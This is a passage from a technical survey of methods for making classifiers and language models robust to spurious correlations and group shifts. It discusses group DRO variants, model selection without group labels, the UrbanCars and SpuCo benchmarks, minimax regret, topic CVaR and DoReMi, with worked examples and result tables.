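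2. Give each training example a margin, which compares its features $\phi(x)$ with the prototypes of its own class and the other class: $s=\cos(\phi(x),\mu_y)-\cos(\phi(x),\mu_{\text{other}})$.
3. Split the training set at the median margin into two environments.
4. Continue training on the mean loss of the two environments, plus a penalty on the variance of their losses and one for failing the scaling test. Save the network at several points.
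5. For each saved network, fit a new last layer to group-balanced validation data, and keep the combination with the highest worst-group accuracy on those data.

With two environments, the higher loss equals the mean plus the square root of the variance. For example, losses of 0.1 and 0.5 have a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.04, and $0.3+0.2=0.5$. Step 4 therefore focuses training on the environment with the higher loss, as group DRO would.

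The split is coarse, though. Even if all 240 minority images in the Waterbirds training set fall in the low-margin half, they make up only 10% of it. Wang and colleagues report 68%, which cannot be the training-set figure and seems to come from a sample of test images.

Their ablations suggest that the environments contribute little once the last layer is refitted. Before refitting, the full method scored 78.9% on Waterbirds, and a version without the two penalties scored 73.0%. After refitting, they scored 90.3% and 90.7%. This agrees with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that robust training mostly changes the last layer.

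On Waterbirds, ProME depends heavily on the group labels in step 5. Refitting on the balanced training data instead of the validation data lowered its score from 92.5% to 73.8%. On CelebA, which has many more minority examples in training, the same change lowered it by only 1.8 points.

### A few labels instead of none

If a small part of the data is labelled with the spurious attribute, a classifier trained on that part can label the rest. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) does this, but gives each example a probability of belonging to each group instead of assigning it to just one. Some Waterbirds images show both land and water, and labelling such an image "water" would count all of its loss towards the wrong group if the label is wrong.

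They first train a classifier on the small labelled set to predict the background $e$. For every training image it gives a probability $\hat{P}(e\mid x)$. The class is already known, so an image of a landbird with a water probability of 0.3 counts as 0.3 of a landbird on water and 0.7 of a landbird on land. Writing $\hat{Q}_{ig}$ for the share of example $i$ in group $g$, and $\tilde{n}_g=\sum_i\hat{Q}_{ig}$ for the effective size of the group, the objective is

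$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\left\{\frac{1}{\tilde{n}_g}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{Q}_{ig}\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde{n}_g}}\right\}.$$

If every share is 0 or 1, this is group DRO with the size adjustment of Sagawa and colleagues.

Ghosal and Li took their labelled examples from the validation set and varied how many they used. Group DRO, in the bottom row, used labels for all of the training and validation sets.

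| Labelled examples | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole validation set | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| 10% of it | 90.3% | 90.6% |
| 5% of it | 89.2% | 89.4% |
| Group DRO, all training and validation labels | 90.7% | 88.7% |

On CelebA, 5% of the validation set is 988 faces, whereas group DRO needed 182,637 labels. The 0.7-point lead is smaller than group DRO's variation between runs (1.5 points), so the two methods are effectively tied, despite the large difference in labels. So few labels can suffice because the first classifier only has to recognise gender, and all 988 faces are examples of that, whatever their hair colour. A subtler shortcut would probably need more labels.

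Guessing a person's gender or ethnicity can be objectionable, particularly if the person chose not to disclose it. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues avoid guessing for this reason. They assume that the approximate share of each group is known, for example from the labelled part of the data. They then consider every way of assigning the unlabelled examples to groups that fits those shares, and train against the worst assignment.

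If the true group assignment is among those considered, the highest worst-group loss across them is at least as high as the true worst-group loss, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the true loss. For a single group, the true share in a sample of $N$ examples lies within $\varepsilon$ of its expected value with probability at least $1-2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. With 4,795 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, this lower bound is about 96%.

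The guarantee can be loose. With no group labels and exact shares, the worst assignment fills the smallest group with the highest-loss examples. The objective then equals CVaR with $\alpha$ set to the smallest group's share, which performed poorly in the experiments above. Having some group labels keeps the method away from this extreme.

### Group labels in the validation set

JTT uses no group labels in training, but Liu and colleagues chose $T$, $\lambda$ and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Learning from Failure fell further, to 44.1% and 24.4%. Selecting by average accuracy led to longer training and weaker penalties, under which the effect of reweighting fades.

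Idrissi and colleagues measured the effect for all seven of their methods. The table gives the mean worst-group accuracy over the four benchmarks.

| Method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 54.4% | 19.7 |
| Upsampling by class | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 |
| Subsampling by class | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 |
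| Upsampling by group | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 |
| Subsampling by group | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 |

ERM with group labels only in validation (73.5%) beats group DRO with group labels only in training (65.6%), so on these benchmarks group labels are more useful for choosing a model than for training one. Without group labels in validation, JTT does worse than ERM, probably because it has two more hyperparameters that can be set badly. Group subsampling loses the least accuracy, which is consistent with its stability in long training.

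The validation set can be small. Liu and colleagues cut it to a tenth of its size on Waterbirds, leaving 119 images, and JTT still reached 86.9%. At a twentieth, it dropped to 76.0%. On CelebA, JTT reached 82.2% with a twentieth of the validation set (993 faces). Judging by their share of the data, only about nine of those faces would be blond men, so one error would change that group's accuracy by 11 points.

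### Choosing a model without group labels

Worst-class accuracy is the simplest substitute for worst-group accuracy. LaBonte and colleagues found that it worked as well for choosing a balancing method, but how well it works depends on the data. ERM's accuracy on CelebA is about 87% on blond people and 97% on everyone else, calculated from the group accuracies that Liu and colleagues report. Selecting for the worst class therefore favours models that predict "blond" more often, which also helps blond men.

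In Waterbirds, by contrast, if the validation set had the same skew as the training set, raising accuracy on waterbirds on land from 72.6% to 90% would raise accuracy on the whole class by less than one point, too little to guide model selection. The actual validation set is balanced, so the same improvement raises class accuracy by almost nine points, but that balance is a form of group information.

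Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, propose a score for model selection that needs neither group labels nor a balanced set. They train a network, without any labels, to recognise altered copies of the same picture, then freeze it and fit a linear classifier for the task on top. This classifier tends to rely on the shortcut, so on Waterbirds its prediction can stand in for the background. They sort the validation images by true label and by this prediction, which gives four cells on Waterbirds, and select the model with the highest accuracy on its worst cell. With many classes, they use the mean accuracy over the cells.

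The same biased predictions also guide training. While the final network trains, the method adds to its score for each class $y$ the term

$$\eta\log\hat{P}(y\mid\hat{y}_{\text{bias}}),$$

where $\hat{y}_{\text{bias}}$ is the biased classifier's answer and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that 85% of the images that the biased classifier calls waterbirds really are waterbirds. With $\eta=1$, each of these images starts with a lead of $\log(0.85/0.15)=1.7$ for "waterbird". The network then gains little by learning the shortcut, since the added term already accounts for it, and has to learn what else separates the classes. The method drops the term at test time.

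The method, called uLA, reached 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA. The ERM scores used for comparison, 72.6% and 47.2%, match those of Liu and colleagues, who used group labels to tune ERM, so the comparison may understate the gain. On a version of a small-photograph dataset with artificial corruptions as the shortcut, the selection score correlated at 0.82 with accuracy on group-balanced test data. The correlation was 0.69 when the biased predictions came from a network trained with labels. Such a network can fit the whole training set, after which its errors no longer reveal the shortcut.

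Wang and colleagues compiled published results and sorted them by how much group information each method uses. The figures in the table come from their list, except those for uLA.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uLA | none | 86.1% | 86.5% | not reported |
| XRM, then group DRO | none | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% |
| EIIL | choosing settings | 78.7% | 83.3% | 67.0% |
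| Just Train Twice | choosing settings | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | choosing settings | 90.4% | 82.0% | 68.7% |
| Deep feature reweighting | fitting the last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| ProME | fitting the last layer | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% |
| Group DRO | training and choosing settings | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% |

The results come from different experiments, so small differences mean little. XRM, another method that infers groups, comes within 3.3 points of group DRO with full group labels on Waterbirds and slightly exceeds it on the other two benchmarks. ProME has the highest scores, with a large lead on CivilComments. But it fits each last layer to the validation labels and then ranks the fitted networks on the same examples, so it belongs with deep feature reweighting and is not a substitute for methods without labels.

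### What training data alone cannot reveal

These successes may partly reflect the choice of benchmarks, which were adopted because ordinary training relies on their shortcuts. Wang and colleagues note that, in general, inputs and labels alone are not enough to identify the features whose link with the label is stable. A method also needs other information or an assumption about how shortcuts behave.

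Training data without group labels are not always enough to identify the spurious feature. Suppose the label and two features, $a$ and $b$, each take the values $+1$ and $-1$. Each feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In one possible world, $a$ is the core feature, and $b$ loses its link with the label after training. In the other world, the roles are reversed. The training data have the same distribution in both worlds, so no algorithm can use them to determine which feature is core, however many examples it has.

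The choice matters whenever the two features disagree. On those inputs, each feature is right half the time in the training data. In deployment, $a$ is right 90% of the time in the first world and 10% in the second, and $b$ is the reverse. Any rule for these inputs, including a random mixture of the two, has an accuracy of exactly 50% averaged over the two worlds.

Real features are seldom so symmetrical, but a method can use the asymmetry only by assuming what it shows about which feature is core. For example, the assumption that the more predictive feature is the core one is right for Waterbirds, apart from a few wrong labels. It is wrong for the coloured digits that Park and colleagues used, where colour agrees with the label in 80% to 99% of the training images, depending on the version, and classifiers that mostly ignore colour reach about 74% accuracy.

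JTT relies on a network learning the shortcut before the core feature. Suppose that in the example the first network learns $a$ first and misclassifies the 10% of examples where $a$ is wrong. With $\lambda=9$, these examples weigh as much as all the others together. Feature $a$ is then right for only half of the weight, while $b$ is still right for 90%, so the second network follows $b$. This is the intended result if $a$ was the shortcut, but if $a$ was the core feature, the second network relies on the shortcut alone and will be right half the time in use.

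Project-Probe-Aggregate gets its outside information from the class names, which indicate that the label is about birds, and Ghosal and Li get theirs from labelled backgrounds. In the two-feature example, very little outside information is needed. If $a$ and $b$ disagree on all of three labelled examples from the setting where the classifier will be used, the feature that is right on most of them has a 97% probability of being the core feature.

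## Several shortcuts, unlisted groups and the cost in average accuracy

Most photographs contain more than one feature that could mislead a classifier. Each yes-or-no shortcut doubles the number of groups, so two classes and ten shortcuts make $2\times2^{10}=2{,}048$ groups. If the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds were divided evenly among them, each group would have two or three images.

In practice the images would be spread very unevenly across the groups. Suppose that each shortcut matches the label in 95% of images, independently of the others. The share of a class in which all $k$ shortcuts fail is then $0.05^k$. In a class of 4,000 images, that is 200 images for one shortcut, 10 for two and, on average, half an image for three. Group subsampling then leaves almost nothing to train on, while upsampling and group DRO repeat the same few images until the network memorises them. Testing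 is also harder, because estimating an accuracy of 90% with a standard error of three points takes 100 images per group, or 204,800 images for 2,048 groups.

### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

Developers usually know about some shortcuts but not others. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset called UrbanCars to test this situation. Each image shows a car on a background with an object beside it, and the task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background (an alley or a forest road, for example) and the object (a fire hydrant or a cow) each independently match the car's class in 95% of training images. The paper's supplement gives 4,000 training images per class, so only about 10 per class have both an unusual background and an unusual object.

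Li and colleagues trained models with several methods, using group labels for both shortcuts or only one. The table gives average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, and how many points lower accuracy is on images with an unusual background, an unusual object or both.

| Method | Shortcuts labelled | Average accuracy | Drop, unusual background | Drop, unusual object | Drop, both unusual |
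|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none in training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group subsampling | both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | both | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group subsampling | background | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | background | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
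| Group DRO | object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group subsampling | object | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | object | 97.4% | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

When only one shortcut was labelled, every method produced models that relied less on that shortcut and more on the other. Group subsampling by background lowered accuracy on images with an unusual object from 86.4% to 56.2%. With labels for both shortcuts, group subsampling nearly eliminated the accuracy gaps, but it kept only about 80 of the 8,000 training images, and average accuracy fell to 71.1%.

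Worst-group accuracy does not show this trade-off. ERM does worst on images where both features are unusual, scoring 28.4%. Every method in the table improves on that figure, even those that do much worse than ERM on images with one unusual feature. Li and colleagues therefore report the three drops separately.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a linear model in which the core feature and the shortcuts are independent once the label is fixed. If feature $j$ matches the label in a share $\rho_j$ of the training data, its *salience* is $s_j=\log\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j}$. With unlimited data, logistic regression gives an image the right label exactly when

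$$s_{\text{core}}+\sum_{j\ \text{agrees}}s_j-\sum_{j\ \text{misleads}}s_j>0,$$

where the sums run over the shortcuts that agree with the true label and those that contradict it. Alavi removes a shortcut by editing images so that it varies at random. Balancing the data on that shortcut has the same effect in this model, because it makes $\rho_j$ equal to one half and the salience zero.

Suppose the core feature is right 90% of the time, giving it a salience of 2.2, and the background and the object are each right 95% of the time, giving each a salience of 2.9. On an image where only the object is unusual, the total is $2.2+2.9-2.9=2.2$, so the answer is right. Balancing on the background removes its contribution, which had offset the misleading object. The total falls to $2.2-2.9=-0.7$, and the answer is wrong. On images where both are unusual, balancing raises the total from $-3.7$ to $-0.7$,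 but the answer is still wrong.

Alavi proves that removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model, although it can lower the accuracy of particular groups. Every group is classified correctly once the core feature's salience exceeds the combined salience of the remaining shortcuts. Five shortcuts that each match the label 60% of the time have a combined salience of only 2.0, so a core feature with a salience of 2.2 outweighs all five. A developer who can remove only a few shortcuts should therefore start with the strongest.

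Deep networks mostly follow the rule. Alavi added a watermark as a second shortcut to bird photographs like those in Waterbirds. Removing the background shortcut raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. In another test, a network learned to tell cats from dogs with four artificial shortcuts, each right 95% of the time. Among 8,000 training images, all four would be expected to mislead in only 0.05 images. ERM scored 99.2% on average but 0.0% on its worst group. Worst-group accuracy was 0.2% with JTT, 34.4% with group DRO and 43.6% with last-layer retraining.

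Training on edited images, with all four shortcuts randomised, reached 70.9%. Editing produces combinations that the original data lack, which reweighting cannot do, but the edits have to be good. On the birds with watermarks, exact edits gave a worst-group accuracy of 98%, whereas edits from a generative model gave 78.9%, below group DRO's 85.6%. Editing also doesn't protect against unlisted shortcuts. When Alavi used eight shortcuts and randomised only four, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on the groups where only the other four were misleading.

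Guessing the groups from a network's early errors has the same problem, because a network learns different shortcuts at different times. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, ERM's answers after one epoch matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. The errors JTT uses therefore depend on when its first network stops training. Stopping after one epoch halved the drop in accuracy for unusual backgrounds, to 8.1 points, but slightly raised the drop for unusual objects, to 13.3. Stopping after two epochs raised the drop for unusual backgrounds to 23.3 points and cut the drop for unusual objects to 5.3.

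Unlisted shortcuts also occur in widely used data. Li and colleagues noticed that many training images of cartons in ImageNet carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to all the validation images, a standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Before this finding, developers using ImageNet could not have included the watermark in their group labels.

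### More classes and slower shortcuts

Networks pick up both shortcuts in UrbanCars within an epoch or two, and there are only two classes. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, built two benchmarks with four classes each:

- **SpuCoAnimals** contains landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. The shortcut is the background, which is land or water for the birds and indoors or outdoors for the dogs. The usual background is 20 times as common as the unusual one, and there are eight groups.
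- **SpuCoSun** contains four kinds of place, such as recreational and residential. The shortcut is an object that an image generator added, such as sports equipment in recreational places. Each kind of object appears in every class, which makes 16 groups, but the usual kind appears in 98.5% of images. Going by the total of 28,092 training images in the dataset's summary table, each of the 12 minority groups has about 35.

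SpuCoSun comes in two versions, which differ in how quickly a network learns the shortcut. The sports equipment is always a golf ball in the fast version, but may be a basketball, a golf ball or a tennis ball in the slow one. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 63.5% on the fast version and 55.8% on the slow one, and that of SPARE, a related method, fell from 66.3% to 62.2%. When the shortcut takes longer to learn, the network also uses some core features from the start, so its early behaviour, on which both methods depend, identifies the minority groups less reliably. EIIL, the method that infers environments, didn't show this drop, scoring 64.4% on the fast version and 65.9% on the slow one.

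Joshi and colleagues trained over 5,000 models and chose their settings using a validation set with group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. SpuCoSun is the slow version.

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | SpuCoAnimals | SpuCoSun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.1% (97.8%) | 56.8% (96.4%) | 39.0% (75.8%) | 29.3% (96.0%) |
| Group balancing | 88.1% (95.5%) | 82.7% (92.8%) | 69.9% (79.1%) | 69.9% (79.1%) |
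| Group DRO | 85.7% (94.3%) | 78.9% (92.7%) | 67.1% (75.1%) | 65.5% (78.2%) |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.6% (93.4%) | 81.9% (92.5%) | 66.5% (80.0%) | 67.3% (79.9%) |

The figures for group balancing are identical on the two new benchmarks, which may be a copying error. Joshi and colleagues conclude that simple balancing beats group DRO everywhere, but group DRO scored higher on CelebA (89.4% against 88.6%). They found that group DRO gave very different weights to minority groups of the same size in SpuCoSun, and suspect that it overfits to a few of them. This can't happen on Waterbirds and CelebA, which have only one minority group per class.

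Joshi and colleagues also report that the gap between average and worst-group accuracy grows almost in proportion to the number of groups. Averaged over all the methods, the gap was at most 5 points with four groups, nearly 10 with eight and 18 with 16. Part of this growth comes from sampling noise. SpuCoSun has about 250 test images per group, so even if every group had a true accuracy of 79%, the lowest of the 16 measured accuracies would on average be about 4.5 points below that. The rest of the growth is probably real, but worst-group scores from benchmarks with different numbers of groups are not directly comparable.

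### When the examples inside a group change

Group DRO guards against changes in the proportions of the groups, but assumes that each group looks the same in use as in training. This is a risky assumption for a group with 56 images. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, allow each group's distribution to change as well. Their uncertainty set is

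$$\mathcal{Q}=\left\{\sum_{g=1}^{G}q_gQ_g\ :\ q_g\ge0,\ \sum_g q_g=1,\ W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}.$$

Here $P_g$ is the training distribution of group $g$ and $Q_g$ is a possible distribution in use. The distance $W_\infty$ is the furthest any example has to move to turn one distribution into the other, measured between the features that enter the network's last layer. Examples must keep their labels. The setting $\varepsilon$ controls the radius, which is how far they can move, and smaller groups have a larger one. On Waterbirds, the radius for waterbirds on land is 7.9 times that for landbirds on land. With $\varepsilon=0$, the set is the same as group DRO's.

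Computing the worst case over this set exactly is difficult, so Jo and colleagues minimise an upper bound on it:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ \max_{\|z'-e(x_i)\|\le\varepsilon_g}\ \ell(h(z'),y_i),$$

where $e(x_i)$ are the features of example $i$, $h$ is the last layer and $\varepsilon_g=\varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$. The bound may be loose, because it allows feature values that no image would produce.

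With two classes and a linear last layer, the inner maximum has a simple form. The most harmful move goes straight towards the decision boundary, so the loss becomes

$$\log\left(1+e^{-\left[y_i(w\cdot e(x_i)+b)-\varepsilon_g\|w\|\right]}\right).$$

An example in a small group has to be on the correct side of the boundary by a larger margin. Unlike the group adjustment of Sagawa and colleagues, the extra term depends on $w$, so it changes the gradient as well as the group weights.

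Training follows the group DRO algorithm with one addition. After drawing an example, the program moves the example's features one gradient step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls them back if they have moved farther than $\varepsilon_g$. It then updates the group weights and the model using the loss at the new position.

To choose $\varepsilon$ without data from the shifted setting, Jo and colleagues order the examples in each group so that similar ones are close together. They hold out the first fifth and the last fifth in turn, and choose the value that gives the best accuracy on the minority group.

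They tested the method by changing the minority group between training and test. The waterbirds on land are all waterfowl, such as mallards, in training and all seabirds, such as gulls, in the test. The blond men in CelebA wear no glasses in training and wear glasses in the test. In a set of coloured digits, one minority group is upright in training and rotated 90 degrees in the test. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The PDE method starts with a balanced subset and gradually adds the rest of the data.

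| Method | Digits, unchanged | Digits, shifted | CelebA, unchanged | CelebA, shifted | Waterbirds, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 65.9% | 89.3% | 59.8% | 91.7% |
| PDE | 72.6% | 65.3% | 91.0% | 56.3% | 84.4% |
| Last-layer retraining, training data only | 59.8% | 28.0% | 80.7% | 50.3% | 89.2% |
| Hierarchical uncertainty set | 73.6% | 71.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% | 93.7% |

On CelebA, glasses lowered group DRO's score by 29.5 points and the hierarchical method's by 18.3. The hierarchical method's lead there is the strongest result, but the test group is small because few of the blond men in CelebA wear glasses. On the digits, group DRO's score varied by 8.2 points between runs, more than the difference between the two methods.

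The shift in Waterbirds was milder. Jo and colleagues corrected the labels of the three mislabelled species for this test. With the same correction and no shift, group DRO scored 94.1% and the hierarchical method 95.1%, so the change of species lowered their scores by 2.4 and 1.4 points.

### Comparisons on real shifts

Real changes between training and use seldom affect only one group. *WILDS*, the collection that includes CivilComments, also covers tumour images from new hospitals and satellite images from later years. In its comparison, ERM lost accuracy on the new data, and existing remedies, including group DRO, did not close the gap. This is unsurprising, because a new hospital is not a mixture of the training hospitals and so lies outside group DRO's uncertainty set. Group DRO does help on CivilComments, where the test groups also appear in training.

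Reweighting does better in the comparison by Yang and colleagues described earlier. Class upsampling and group DRO over the classes both beat ERM by about 4.5 points of worst-group accuracy on average, so the gain comes from balancing the classes. Shen and Zhao point out that the comparison includes no statistical test of the differences between methods.

These results support reweighting when the test set has the same groups as the training set in different proportions. They give little reason to expect reweighting to help on data from new places or later years, where Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of network and pretraining mattered more.

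### Why average accuracy falls

Minimising the worst group's loss can lower average accuracy even when the groups are correct and stable. In the 2019 comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 91.4% but lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%. The shortcut helps predict the label in the original data, so a classifier that ignores it has less information to use.

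Suppose a classifier always recognises the bird in 80% of images, and the bird is too blurred to identify in the rest. The background matches the bird in 95% of images. A classifier that uses the background only for the blurred images has an average accuracy of $80+0.95\times20=99\%$. On the minority groups, it gets every blurred image wrong and scores 80%. A classifier that ignores the background has to guess on the blurred images, so it scores 90% on every group. Ignoring the background therefore raises worst-group accuracy by 10 points and lowers average accuracy by 9. No training method can avoid this loss, because the blurred images contain no other information about the bird.

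For regression, Bombari and Mondelli give a lower bound on the error that results from relying on the background. Let $C$ be the covariance described earlier, which measures that reliance. If the outputs and labels both have mean zero and variance one, the expected squared error on images with independent objects and backgrounds is at least $2-2\sqrt{1-C^2}$. A covariance of 0.6 therefore means an error of at least 0.4, compared with an error of 1 from always answering zero.

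Shen and Zhao trace the fall in average accuracy to a mismatch between the training objective and the test data. A developer needs to know the proportions of the test distribution to choose the best weights for it. For Waterbirds, suppose a fraction $r$ of the images in use come from ERM's worst group and the rest follow the training proportions. ERM's accuracy is then $97.0-33.3r$, and group DRO's is at least $93.5-2.1r$, so group DRO is better once $r$ exceeds about 11%. On SpuCoSun, where group DRO lowered average accuracy by 17.8 points, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 33%.

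These thresholds concern average accuracy only. If errors on a minority group are especially harmful, group DRO may be worth using well below them.

### When one group has noisy labels

The other cost arises when a group is hard for reasons that training cannot fix, like the blurred images in Słowik and Bottou's example. Noisy labels have the same effect. Suppose that two hospitals supply the groups, that each group contains both classes, and that a random 30% of the second hospital's labels are wrong. Even a perfect model of that hospital's data can only give the recorded label a probability of 70% or 30%, so its mean loss is at least

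$$-0.7\ln0.7-0.3\ln0.3=0.61.$$

If the first hospital's loss is 0.05, the second hospital's loss stays higher however well the model fits it. With a step size of 0.01 for the weights, the 0.56 difference leaves the first hospital with less than 0.4% of the weight after 1,000 updates. Its loss can then rise to 0.61, which corresponds to a probability of about 54% for the correct label, without increasing the objective.

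Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, use a similar remedy to Słowik and Bottou's. They subtract from each group's loss the lowest loss $L_g^*$ that any allowed model could reach on that group, and call the difference the group's *regret*, or *excess risk*. The noisy hospital's regret is zero once the model fits its data as well as possible, so the weight moves to the other hospital.

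Agarwal and Zhang give an example in which the two objectives choose different models. The task is to estimate the means of two groups with a single number, under squared loss. Every value in the first group is 0.1. Values in the second group are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so their mean is 0.5. The only allowed estimates are 0.3 and 0.6.

| Answer | Loss, first group | Loss, second group | Highest loss | Regret, first group | Regret, second group | Highest regret |
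|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

Group DRO gives 0.6, which lowers the noisy group's loss by 0.03 and raises the other group's by 0.21. Minimising the highest regret gives 0.3, which is closer to the two means overall.

Minimising the highest regret can also select a poor model, as Agarwal and Zhang acknowledge. Suppose one model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two groups, and another has losses of 0.51 and 0.4. A third model has losses of 0 and 1, so the best possible loss on the first group is 0. The highest regret is 0.5 for the first model and 0.51 for the second, so the regret objective selects the first. That model's loss is only 0.01 lower on the first group, but it is 0.9 instead of 0.4 on the second. Group DRO selects the second model, which most people would prefer.

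The correction also does nothing if each group contains only one label, as in Waterbirds and CelebA. A model that always answers "waterbird" has a loss of almost zero on waterbirds on land, even if some of those labels are wrong. So $L_g^*$ is zero for every group, and regret is the same as the raw loss. Słowik and Bottou's estimate avoids this because its model also trains on the other groups, at a lower weight, and so still has to tell the classes apart.

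Excess risk suits groups such as hospitals or kinds of patient, which contain every label. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) applies it to patients grouped by which medical tests they have had. Patients with fewer tests are harder to diagnose, so the lowest achievable loss differs between groups. To estimate it, Konti and colleagues train a separate model for each group and measure its loss on held-out patients, choosing the type of model on a further split so that the estimate isn't too optimistic. They then subtract a margin for sampling error. Low estimates are safer because, if an estimate is too high, a group that could still improve appears to have reached its lowest loss and is given less weight.

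Their method cut worst-group loss by up to 79% compared with other methods on medical data. But it also maps all the groups into a shared set of features, so the excess-risk objective may account for only part of the gain.

Estimating $L_g^*$ requires solving one extra training problem per group, as in the two-stage algorithm of *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024). This is practical for a few hospitals, but with 2,048 groups it would take a lot of computation, and most of them would be too small to give a usable estimate.

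## Robust objectives in language models and reward models

In the benchmarks above, a classifier chooses from a few labels. A language model instead predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens in a text, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Most sentences could continue in several ways, so this loss stays well above zero however large the model is. It was about 1.4 to 1.6 for the 8-billion-parameter models discussed below.

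Group weights therefore keep their influence, unlike in a classifier that fits all its training data. But raw losses are harder to compare between groups, because some kinds of text are less predictable than others. Group DRO on raw losses would concentrate on the least predictable text, just as it concentrated on the hospital with noisy labels in the earlier example.

The groups also differ, since they may be text sources, topics, or survey respondents' countries, and are seldom defined by a label and a shortcut together. A lower loss on the worst of these groups does not show that a model relies less on any particular feature.

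### Robust training over topics

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* that adding training text on other subjects can make a model worse at predicting text on the original subject. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the mean loss per token, so lower is better. A model trained on restaurant reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews, while one trained on 10% reviews and 90% news had a perplexity of 43.

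Their remedy, topic CVaR, applies conditional value at risk to topics instead of single examples:

1. Sort the sentences into ten topics with an algorithm that finds words that tend to occur together.
2. For each topic, fit a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one, and subtract its loss from the language model's loss on that topic.
3. Rank the topics by their average past loss after this subtraction. Starting with the worst, give each topic up to $1/\alpha$ times its share of the training text, until the weights add up to 1.
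4. Update the language model with these weights.

Suppose three topics make up 20%, 70% and 10% of the text and have losses of 40, 30 and 60. With $\alpha=0.2$, the third topic gets its maximum weight of 0.5, the first gets the remaining 0.5 and the second gets none. In practice, Oren and colleagues gave every topic at least a tenth of its usual weight for stability.

When trained on the mixture with 10% reviews, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points relative to ordinary training. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews, which were not in the training text. Without topics, the method concentrated on the worst individual sentences, many of them garbled, and perplexity rose above 80. Without the subtraction in step 2, it trained almost entirely on news. Oren and colleagues did not test equal weights for all topics, so their results do not show how much of the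 gain simple balancing would have achieved.

### Reusing the weights from a small model

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses group DRO to choose a data mixture, then discards the robust model. Its groups are the 22 domains (sources) of the Pile, a large public collection of text.

1. Train a reference model with 280 million parameters on the Pile in its default proportions.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, by group DRO on the objective

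$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\alpha}\ \sum_{i}\alpha_i\big(L_i(\theta)-L_i^{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the weight of domain $i$ and the $L_i$ are mean losses per token. Each mini-batch draws equally from all domains.

3. Average the weights $\alpha_i$ over all the training steps.
4. Draw a new dataset in these proportions and train the large model on it in the ordinary way.

The difference in the objective, called the *excess loss*, is high when the reference model predicts a text well but the proxy model does not yet. Słowik and Bottou subtract a constant from each group's loss for the same purpose as subtracting the reference loss here.

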